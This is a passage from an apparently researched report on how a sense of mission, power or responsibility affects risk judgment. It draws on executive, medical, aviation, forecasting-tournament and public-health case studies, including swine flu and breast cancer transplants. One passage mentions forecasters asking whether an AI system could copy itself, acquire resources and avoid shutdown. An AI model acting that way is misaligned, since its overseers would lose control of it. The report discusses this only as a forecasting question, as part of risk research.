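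A confident leader can also influence how others assess a risk. The Strategic Management Society reports research by Christopher Tuggle and colleagues in which narcissistic chief executives kept board discussions of risk taking positive in tone, and more resources then went to risky strategies. A board meant to check the leader's judgment may adopt it instead.

### Executives who hold on to their stock options

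The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' confidence by how they handled their own stock options. Chief executives often receive options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Once the shares are worth much more than that, an executive whose salary and reputation already depend on the company should usually cash in the options and spread the risk. Malmendier and Tate classified executives who kept holding valuable options, in some cases until the last year before they expired, as overconfident.

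In a 2005 paper, Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident executives invested heavily when their companies had plenty of cash and cut back when they would have needed to raise money from outside. Their explanation is that these executives think investors undervalue the company, so selling new shares seems too expensive. In a 2008 paper, they found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher for overconfident executives. If an ordinary executive had a 10% chance of making one in a given year, an overconfident executive's chance would be about 15%. The buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.9% when an overconfident executive announced a deal, compared with 0.12% for other executives. For a company worth $10 billion, these are losses of $90 million and $12 million.

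Malmendier and Tate considered whether executives might keep their stock options because of inside knowledge or a taste for risk rather than misplaced confidence. Holding the options didn't generally pay off, which counts against inside knowledge, and a taste for risk wouldn't explain the executives' reluctance to raise outside money.

Chatterjee and Hambrick object to the word "overconfident" because an observer can't fairly apply it to a particular acquisition without knowing that deal's chance of success. Knowing that the average acquisition loses money, or how the deal turned out, isn't enough. This is a good objection to judging one person by one decision, but it is weaker for a group. If 100 executives are each 90% sure that their deals will succeed and 60 of the deals fail, the group was very probably overconfident, even though nobody can say which members were.

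### How power affects confidence

A person who believes that billions of lives depend on her also believes that she has enormous power. In five studies published in 2006, Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky tested whether feeling powerful changes how people see danger. People who generally felt powerful were more optimistic about risks, as were people prompted to think about having power. Participants also chose the gamble in the disease problem more often after the researchers had subtly brought power to mind, and this effect was separate from that of the problem's wording. Anderson and Galinsky concluded that power leads to risk taking by making people more optimistic about the risks, which would be a distortion of risk judgment in this report's sense.

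Nathanael Fast and colleagues found in 2012 that power also makes people overconfident in their decisions. In three of their five experiments, participants recalled a time when they had power over someone. In another, the researchers assigned participants to high-power or low-power roles. Those who felt powerful trusted their own judgment too much and lost money as a result. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent in the area where they had power.

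Recall exercises can mislead because participants who have just described being in charge may guess that the researchers expect them to act boldly, or may have recalled a time when they were good at something as well as powerful. Assigning roles avoids the second problem, but several experiments in one paper don't replace a successful replication by a different laboratory. Experiments that use subtle reminders of an idea, like the one in the disease problem, have often failed to replicate when other researchers repeated them.

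The best-known replication failure in this area involved "power posing", or taking up an expansive posture. An early experiment suggested that it made people feel more powerful and take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people, who reported feeling more powerful but took no more risks. This shows that feeling powerful doesn't always lead to bolder choices. It doesn't refute the experiments on recalled or assigned power, because a posture doesn't give people control over anything.

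Real power usually comes with responsibility, which may have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Edelson and colleagues described earlier, people wanted to be more certain before making a choice that affected their whole group. Someone who feels powerful might see less danger but also demand more certainty before acting. No experiment has tested which effect would be stronger when the group is all of humanity.

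### Whether the mission or the inflated self-image comes first

If a survey found that people who expect to save humanity are unusually grandiose, the mission might have made them grandiose, or grandiose people might have sought out the mission. Preliminary data from China, mentioned by Gebauer and colleagues, have the same ambiguity. Government officials there scored higher on communal narcissism than students did. Holding office may have convinced the officials that they were unusually good, or they may have gone into government because they already thought so. Gebauer and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the officials valued serving the group more than the students did.

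Some evidence suggests that the inflated self-image forms before people begin their careers. In other preliminary work that Gebauer and colleagues describe, people who knew the parents of communal narcissists recalled the parents telling their children how extraordinarily caring the children were. Groups may also choose confident people to lead them. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) combined earlier studies and found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders, although extraversion could explain this. Narcissists rated themselves as more effective leaders, but other people didn't.

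The experiments with assigned power suggest that a role can also raise a person's confidence, at least briefly. A person might join a project because she thinks highly of herself, then think even more highly of herself once she has admirers and staff. Because of the unilateralist's curse, people who go ahead with a harmful project can look overconfident even if their self-image is ordinary.

A lottery could separate the effect of the mission from the kind of people it attracts. Imagine 200 qualified applicants for 100 places on a project to prevent a global catastrophe. Before the draw, their communal narcissism averages 4.6, compared with about 3.8 in Gebauer's samples. Two years later, the winners average 5.0 and the losers still average 4.6. Working on the project can't explain the initial gap of 0.8, because nobody had started. The later gap of 0.4 is the effect of winning a place. These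 numbers are invented. The method would work for fellowships and training programs that have more good applicants than places.

To measure risk judgment, the researchers would also have to ask both groups to estimate particular dangers, including some with a known accident rate. If the winners became more grandiose but their estimates stayed as accurate as the losers', the mission would have changed their self-image without distorting their judgment. If they underestimated only the dangers of their own project, the distortion would be specific to the mission.

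Major companies won't choose their chief executives at random, so researchers would need a weaker test. They could follow people before and after a promotion and compare them with colleagues who narrowly missed it. They would have to keep track of those who left, because if modest people quit more often, the remaining staff would look more grandiose on average even if nobody had changed. Disappointment could also lower the self-image of those who missed out, which would make the promotion seem to inflate people's self-image more than it does.

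## How doctors, safety-critical workers and forecasters judge danger

Doctors, pilots and anesthesiologists make decisions that other people's lives depend on. They are responsible for one patient or one planeload at a time, so their records can't show how people are affected by believing that they are responsible for billions of lives. The records are still evidence about whether real responsibility for lives is enough to make someone a good judge of danger.

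### Doctors and hard cases

In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received information about each case in stages and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after each stage. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, a drop of about 90%, while their average confidence fell by about 11%, from 7.2 to 6.4. Doctors who felt more confident asked for fewer additional tests.

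Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, calls the harder cases "extremely hard" in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, and Moore and Healy found that people generally overestimate their scores on hard tasks. A doctor whose expectations come from ordinary patients will look overconfident when a researcher gives her two very unusual cases, even if her confidence matches her accuracy in her own clinic.

Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, tried to avoid this problem by writing 60 realistic cases of acute headache. For each case, 52 French physicians decided whether the patient needed investigation within 24 hours, then marked their confidence on a scale from guessing to certainty. They were overconfident on average, but more confident in their correct decisions than in their wrong ones. Specialty and seniority made little difference. The ability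 to tell which decisions are less reliable may matter more than the average error, since a doctor who is slightly too sure of everything can still send the right patients for a second opinion.

Other studies found less of that ability. Among the internal medicine residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, differences in average confidence explained only about 3% of the differences in accuracy. The residents wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a gap that could be due to chance. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a review of 77 studies by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, found little sign of good calibration at any level of experience. Some of the studies reported underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Experienced clinicians did seem better at recognizing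 a complex case and lowering their confidence.

Feedback helps people match their confidence to their accuracy, but perhaps only when the task is manageable. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* compared interns who received no feedback, feedback on their performance or information feedback. On easy cases, confidence accounted for 6% of the differences in accuracy with no feedback, 11% with performance feedback and 22% with information feedback. On difficult cases, it accounted for only 1% or 2% in all three groups.

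Most of this evidence comes from written cases, with no real patients at risk. In a 2000 study of real patients, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont asked 343 doctors to predict how long 468 people entering hospice care would live. Only 20% of the predictions were within a third of the actual survival time, and 63% were too optimistic. Overall, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of about five. Doctors who had known the patient longer made less accurate predictions.

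Of the studies of professionals here, this one comes closest to showing that concern for the people at risk makes someone underrate the danger. It doesn't prove this, because patients weren't randomly assigned to doctors, and a doctor who has treated a patient for years may be optimistic because he remembers her in better health. But the doctors gave these estimates to the researchers, not to the dying patients, so a wish to comfort them can't easily explain the optimism.

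### Why anesthesia and flying became safer

Anesthesia and commercial aviation have a much better record than diagnosis. In 2012, Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anesthetics and found that deaths due solely to anesthesia fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s, although patients were sicker in the later period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

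Fast feedback is one likely reason. An anesthesiologist who gives too much of a drug may see the patient's blood pressure drop within minutes. An internist who misses a cancer may never hear about it, because the patient goes to another hospital. Aiyer and colleagues point out that clinicians who hear nothing can carry on as if they had been right.

Both fields also collect reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues published interviews with 47 anesthesia staff, who described 359 preventable incidents. Human error played a part in 82% of them, and outright equipment failure in only 14%. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for aviation. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so regulators learn about errors that pilots would otherwise hide for fear of punishment. Since errors are far more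 common than crashes, the reports reveal hazards that would not appear in a list of accidents.

The third candidate is junior staff's authority to object. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew errors. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. When the captain flies, a subordinate watches for mistakes. But captains may also take the controls in the worst weather, which would produce the same pattern. Airlines now train first officers to challenge captains and captains to listen.

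It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, because aircraft, drugs and monitors improved over the same years. Trials that isolated one change have often shown less benefit than hoped. Jakob Møller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to anesthesia with or without a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Staff using the device noticed 19 times as many cases of low oxygen, but it didn't clearly reduce complications overall. Even so, 80% of the anesthesiologists said they felt more secure when using it. After eight hospitals around the world introduced surgical checklists, an idea borrowed from aviation, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced them, it went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be chance.

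These records measure accidents, not estimates of danger, so they don't show that pilots judge risk better than internists. In 2000, Bryan Sexton, Eric Thomas and Robert Helmreich came closer to measuring judgment with surveys of more than 30,000 airline crew and 1,033 operating-room and intensive-care staff. When asked whether they could perform effectively at critical moments even when tired, 70% of senior surgeons said they could, compared with 47% of senior anesthesiologists and 26% of pilots. A hierarchy in which seniors don't take input from juniors was rejected by 97% of pilots and 55% of senior surgeons.

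All three groups are responsible for lives, so responsibility alone can't explain the difference. For decades, pilots have worked in a system designed to guard against their own mistakes. They also have a personal reason for caution because they are on the plane, but anyone building a technology that could kill all of humanity has the same reason. On this evidence, a builder whose team saw itself the way surgeons see themselves would set the 15% estimate in the race example too low.

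### Forecasts of human extinction

People who study threats to humanity get almost no feedback on the estimates that matter most. The largest set of such estimates comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose short-run questions came up earlier. According to an account Bridget Williams wrote with the organizers, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists took part. Between June and October, they made forecasts alone and then in teams, explained their reasons in writing, and could earn money by persuading others.

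The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall results. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
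| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion made no material difference to either side's views. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments, and said that replies were slow and often looked hasty.

The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive follow-up in 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, discussing and meeting by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (extinction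 or a permanent collapse of civilization) fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited a reason from outside the project, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk.

The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. They disagreed about more basic matters. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer,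 as the skeptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the worried group gave 40%.

### How the near-term forecasts fared

The specialists predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress AI systems later made on four benchmarks, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

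The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply predicting that nothing would change.

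Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did. AI progressed faster than either group expected, and climate technology progressed more slowly. The AI specialists may have come closer because they know more about the field, or because specialists expect fast progress in whatever technology they study and AI happened to progress fast. Four AI benchmarks and two climate indicators are too few to tell which explanation is right.

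Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI, and events seem to have persuaded them after argument had failed to. At the end of the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labor would exist by 2070. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2100, and expected it around 2047 if it came at all, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The second definition is less demanding and the panel is different, but the change is too large for those differences to explain all of it. Specialists on the panel gave the same 80% and a median year of 2050.

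The panel's specialists and superforecasters also gave similar estimates for smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% among specialists and 70% among superforecasters.

These findings don't show that the two groups now agree about extinction. In the 2023 follow-up, skeptics and worried participants already gave almost the same chance of very powerful AI by 2100 (90% and 88%), yet their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

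### Knowledge, selection or inflation

Specialists may give higher estimates of extinction risk because they know more. They may also do so because people who already fear a danger are more likely to study it, or because working on a danger makes it seem greater. Only the last of these would mean that the mission distorts their judgment.

The evidence for selection is fairly good. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. According to a commenter on the tournament's announcement, 51% of specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the specialists who stayed may have been an unusual group. In the 2023 follow-up, the funder's staff and the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants.

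The results fit less well with the idea that working on a danger makes people overestimate that danger in particular. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological weapons and nuclear war. If the work affected only estimates of the danger being studied, AI researchers' estimates for nuclear war should be similar to everyone else's. A general belief that civilization is fragile would explain the pattern better, and people could have formed that belief before or after choosing their careers.

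Karger and colleagues favor an explanation closer to inflation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views more freely when no result will show they were wrong. But someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI surpasses humans would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. That belief doesn't as easily explain why these participants misjudged other people's views. Their mistake resembles the common error of assuming that others agree, which needn't involve a sense of mission.

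These estimates may depend on how the question was asked. In a companion survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when a different version asked for odds and gave different examples. Nobody ran this comparison on the specialists or superforecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, expected a weaker effect on them because they had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousandth as large would matter, since the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% differ only by a factor of eight.

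So the tournament can't show that specialists exaggerate. That would take a before-and-after comparison like the lottery described earlier.

### Answering to somebody else

Having to explain their judgments might help people who can't tell how well they judge a danger. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who later worked on the extinction tournament, reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it improved thinking only under certain conditions. People became more self-critical when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and whose views they didn't know. People who knew the audience's views tended to move toward them, and those who had already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they had done.

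In one of these experiments, from 1987, Tetlock and Jae Il Kim had people predict how strangers had answered a personality test. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to explain their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. Those who found out only after reading the evidence didn't improve nearly as much.

What people expect to be judged on also affects their decisions. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less money into a failing product when they expected to be judged on how they decided than when they expected to be judged on the result. Someone judged on the result has a reason to keep investing until it looks better.

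Later work by Welton Chang and colleagues complicates this. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. This probably differed from earlier work because the forecasters kept seeing results and could learn from them. People held accountable for their accuracy about human extinction can't learn this way, because their forecasts will never be scored.

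A leader with a mission often answers to staff and donors who mostly share her goal. She knows what they hope to hear, and she committed herself in public years ago. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, explaining a decision to them could make her more certain without making her more accurate.

### Committees that can stop a trial

One way medicine deals with committed researchers is to have other people decide whether a trial should stop. In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they come in, while the researchers treating the patients don't see them. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is harmful, clearly beneficial or ineffective. The sponsor usually makes the final decision but rarely has a good reason to ignore the advice.

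The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why this is useful. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often come before sudden death, and encainide and flecainide suppress them, so many doctors already prescribed these drugs to save lives. The trial's planners chose a statistical test that could detect only a benefit. Its monitoring board added a limit for harm and, in April 1989, recommended stopping both drugs. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Doctors who sincerely believed in the treatment had seen it appear to work, because the irregular heartbeats went away.

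A committee can also stop a trial too soon. If it checks the data five times and uses the usual 5% threshold each time, a useless treatment has about a 14% chance of appearing effective or harmful at least once. Committees therefore require much stronger evidence at early checks. Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 similar trials that didn't, and found much larger effects in the ones that stopped early. A treatment that cut deaths by 20% in a complete trial would typically appear to cut them by about 43% in a trial that stopped early. This happens because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is, and the same kind of selection makes people look overconfident under the unilateralist's curse.

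A committee of this kind can work even if the researchers judge danger badly or lack modesty, as long as it has patients who didn't get the treatment to compare against, deaths it can count, and a sponsor willing to listen. Outside evaluators at AI companies have a harder job because they are looking for signs of a disaster that hasn't happened.

### When the feared event can happen only once

Much of the above depends on repetition, as a simple statistical rule shows. If a harm hasn't occurred in n independent tries, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. After 100,000 anesthetics without a death, a hospital can conclude that the risk is below about 3 in 100,000. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, each year is a single try. Ten years without one are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 26%, and showing that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 such years.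 In Jones's model, the best choice at a yearly risk of 1% is the opposite of the best choice at 2%, and we could not use a record of survival to distinguish those risks in time.

There is also no untreated group to compare with, and no colleague who can study the accident afterward and warn the next team. The only remaining evidence is near misses and smaller accidents, which are informative to the extent that they have the same causes as the disaster people fear. For instance, the skeptics in the 2023 follow-up said they would raise their estimate of an AI catastrophe about tenfold if evaluators found a system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

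People don't always read near misses as warnings. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed in 2008 that people who learned that earlier missions had escaped disaster by luck made riskier choices than people who hadn't. Participants also rated a manager whose spacecraft had narrowly avoided failure about as highly as one whose mission had gone well.

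## Case histories from medicine and biology laboratories

Knowing how a mission ended also changes how people read its history. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to evaluate medical decisions, such as whether to operate, and told them how each patient fared. The students rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things whether the patient lived or died. Readers of a case history, like those students, judge decisions already knowing the outcome.

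The way people choose cases is a bigger problem. Imagine 200 medical programs, half of them led by people who talk of saving millions of lives, and suppose 10 in each half go badly wrong. A historian who studies the 10 failures from the first half will find such talk in every one, even though it made no difference to the failure rate. Three of the four cases below are famous because they failed or frightened people, and one because it succeeded, so they can't show how often people are misled by believing their work will save millions of lives.

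Case histories can show how a belief about the stakes figured in a real decision, and whether and how the estimate of danger changed along the way. For each case, it helps to ask what people thought was at stake, what risk they estimated, what evidence they had, and what else could explain their choice.

### The swine flu program of 1976

In early 1976 an unfamiliar influenza virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country before winter, but the pandemic never came. Joseph Califano, a later health secretary, asked a professor of government and a doctor to work out what had happened. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is their reconstruction of the decision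 from official files and interviews.

The evidence was one death, 13 sick men and perhaps 500 infections, all at one army camp in New Jersey. Health officials looked for the virus elsewhere in the state, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other human outbreak. Two theories still made the cluster look ominous. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. According to the other theory, old strains return once enough people without immunity have been born, and a swine strain seemed to be due.

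On March 10 the vaccine advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) met to decide what to recommend. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but none said so at the meeting, because they regarded such numbers as personal judgment rather than science. Few expected a disease as severe as that of 1918.

Within five days those odds had turned into a certainty. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and mentioned the 450,000 American deaths of 1918 near the top. After meeting Sencer, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976." Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of spread and a separate 2% chance of 1918-like severity would make another 1918 very unlikely. Multiplied together,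 they give 1 in 2,500. If that event killed a million people, the expected toll would be 400. With 20% for each chance, it would be 40,000. (Milder pandemics would add to both figures.)

The 1918 comparison doesn't seem to have distorted most of the advisers' estimates, which look reasonable for a new strain that had spread between people. The distortion happened as the advice moved up the government, because officials wrote down how bad a pandemic could be but not how likely it was. When Mathews asked for the probability, he was told it was "unknown." He later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a 2% or 5% risk hadn't been worth the money.

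Mathews may have been right to act. By Neustadt and Fineberg's account, the vaccine was later found to carry about a 1 in 2 million risk of death, so vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100. If the chance of a pandemic was 2% and the vaccine prevented half of all flu deaths, vaccination would on average have saved more people than it killed as long as an unchecked pandemic would kill more than 10,000 Americans, far fewer than died in the pandemic of 1957. If months without a case had lowered the chance to 1 in 10,000, that threshold would have risen to 2 million deaths. Nobody had put a number on the chance of a pandemic in March, so officials had no estimate to revise in the summer.

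One adviser, the public health professor Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. No one at the meeting answered him. CDC staff had already rejected stockpiling because they thought air travel could spread flu across the country faster than clinics could respond. Sencer then combined manufacturing and vaccination into a single decision with a two-week deadline. Only the manufacturers needed a decision that soon, because they had to order eggs to grow the vaccine in.

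Reuel Stallones, another adviser, described the reasoning as a four-box table showing whether there was a pandemic and whether there was a vaccination program. Only a pandemic without a program counted as a public health failure. The table had no place for harm from the vaccine or for other health work the program would displace. Neustadt and Fineberg comment that health was an absolute value for these doctors. That resembles the sacred values described earlier, and it made acting seem to have no downside.

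Some participants seem to have enjoyed the role of rescuer. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer may have seen himself as a hero, and that Ford may have welcomed the chance to do something simple and decent. But participants had many other motives. Kilbourne had a theory to defend, Stallones wanted more respect for epidemiology, and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, wanted the public to value prevention. Officials also feared blame. One warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, and a participant in the White House discussions called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if they rejected its proposal.

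The commitment to saving lives can't explain who wanted to go ahead, because the doubters shared it. Alexander favored caution because he didn't want to put foreign material into 200 million people unless they needed it. Many CDC staff were also unenthusiastic, but felt that the ethic of preventive medicine required them to go ahead.

The program then became hard to stop, much as research on escalation of commitment would predict. By late July the world had gone six months without a new case, and the vaccine makers couldn't get insurance. Congress seemed likely to drop the matter until a mysterious lung disease killed people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu was a possible cause for four days, until laboratory tests ruled it out on August 5. Congress still passed a law protecting the manufacturers a few days later.

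Vaccination began on October 1. More than 40 million people got a shot before officials suspended the program on December 16 because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Early data suggested that vaccinated people were 11 times as likely to develop it, with a risk of about 1 in 105,000. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of 7.6 times, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar argued 30 years later, in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, that a risk that small would have been easy to accept during a pandemic. Kilbourne also defended his "unyielding position" in favor of immediate vaccination, writing in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that it was the best use of the science available.

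Neustadt and Fineberg list seven failings, beginning with specialists' overconfidence in theories built on meager evidence. The others are:

- personal agendas that happened to point the same way
- health professionals' zeal to make their political superiors do the right thing
- deciding more than they had to, too early
- treating uncertainty in a way that left no basis for reconsidering
- too few questions about the science and about whether the plan would work
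- neglect of the press and of the agencies' long-term credibility

The zeal is the closest of these to a salvation framing. Neustadt and Fineberg admit that they wrote with hindsight, and they also credit the program with achievements. It vaccinated twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign, and its monitoring system was good enough to track a very rare side effect. If the virus had come back that winter, historians might now describe the same zeal as foresight.

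### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

The swine flu epidemic that officials feared never came, but breast cancer in the 1980s was killing tens of thousands of American women a year. Doctors thought they could save many of them with very high doses of chemotherapy. Chemotherapy kills cancer cells, but a large enough dose also destroys the bone marrow, which makes blood. Doctors therefore removed some of a patient's marrow or blood-forming cells, gave her a dose that would otherwise have killed her, and then returned the cells. Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation* traces the idea to a wider belief in medicine that more treatment is better.

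The early transplant studies had no comparison group. Tumors often shrank after the transplant, and the patients lived longer than women with advanced breast cancer usually did. But doctors offered the procedure mainly to younger, fitter women whose tumors had already responded to chemotherapy. In 1997 Zia Rahman and colleagues looked back at women in Texas who had received only ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for a transplant survived for a median of 30 months, and the rest for 17. Patient selection could therefore explain much of the apparent benefit.

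Doctors knew the treatment was dangerous. According to a registry study by Karen Antman and colleagues, 22% of North American breast cancer patients who received it in 1989 died within 100 days. By 1995 the figure had fallen to 5%. A woman who expects to die within two years may reasonably accept a 5% risk for a good chance of a cure. Doctors misjudged the benefit more than the danger, and as the procedure became safer, proving that it worked may have seemed less urgent.

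Insurers often refused to pay because they considered the treatment experimental, and they were right that nobody had shown it to work. But to the public, they seemed to be trading lives for money, the kind of trade that outraged participants in Tetlock's hospital experiment. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, who had died after her insurer refused to cover a transplant and her family raised the money themselves. The next year the US government required the health plans of federal employees to cover the treatment, and several states passed similar laws.

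Only a trial that assigned women to treatments at random could settle the matter, and confidence in the transplant made such trials hard to run. A doctor who is sure that a treatment saves lives may think it wrong to deny it to half her patients at random. Patients also had reason not to enroll, because a trial gave them only about an even chance of getting a transplant, while women who could pay, or whose insurers would, could get one outside the trial. *The demise of bone marrow transplants for breast cancer* (2003) reports that several large studies ran late because women declined to enroll. One American trial, led by Edward Stadtmauer, took about seven years to recruit 553 women. Meanwhile, some 30,000 women had the treatment, according to CancerNetwork. The history *False hope* (Rettig et al., 2007) describes how it spread before anyone had evaluated it carefully.

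For years the best evidence for treating breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants came from Werner Bezwoda, a cancer specialist in Johannesburg. In 1995 he reported a randomized trial of 90 women in which tumors disappeared in 51% of those who received high doses and 4% of those who didn't. He reported another success at a meeting in 1999, but according to Internet Scout's *Breast Cancer Studies Raise Doubts Over Bone Marrow Transplants*, four other studies presented there found no difference in survival. American researchers who wanted to repeat his work visited his hospital in early 2000 and couldn't match the patients' records to his claims. He admitted misrepresenting his results, and a later audit discredited the 1995 trial as well. Nobody knows whether he lied for fame or because he thought the treatment worked and needed more evidence behind it. Other doctors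 had hoped for his results and had little reason to doubt them.

In Stadtmauer's trial, doctors randomly assigned 199 of the women whose tumors had responded to ordinary chemotherapy to get a transplant or not. Three years later, 32% of the transplant group were alive, compared with 38% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Susan G. Komen, a breast cancer charity, summarizes an analysis by Cynthia Farquhar and colleagues of six trials with 850 women whose cancer had spread. The transplants delayed the return or growth of the cancer but made no difference to overall survival. The treatment killed 15 of the 438 women assigned to high doses (3.4%) and 2 of the 412 others (0.5%).

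That gap of about three percentage points comes to roughly 900 extra deaths from treatment among 30,000 women. Total deaths didn't necessarily rise by 900, because survival was similar in both groups. The high doses may have caused about as many deaths as they delayed by treating the cancer. The women endured a much harsher treatment and didn't live longer on average.

The desire to save lives was only one reason the treatment spread. Hospitals earned a lot from transplants, patients were desperate, and judges and legislators responded to individual women rather than statistics. The National Breast Cancer Coalition, an organization of patients and advocates whose wish to save women's lives was at least as strong, drew the opposite conclusion from the trials. Its president, Fran Visco, recommends against the procedure in California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER*.

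### Making bird flu spread through the air

In both earlier cases, people who hoped to save lives endangered the patients they were treating. In 2011, two laboratories risked a mistake that could have harmed people everywhere.

H5N1, a bird flu virus, had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, though milder cases had probably gone uncounted. It rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands gave the virus several mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret, since flu affects ferrets much as it does humans. After ten rounds it could spread through the air between cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, working in Wisconsin and Tokyo, got a similar result with a hybrid virus that had one gene from H5N1 and the rest from the 2009 pandemic virus.

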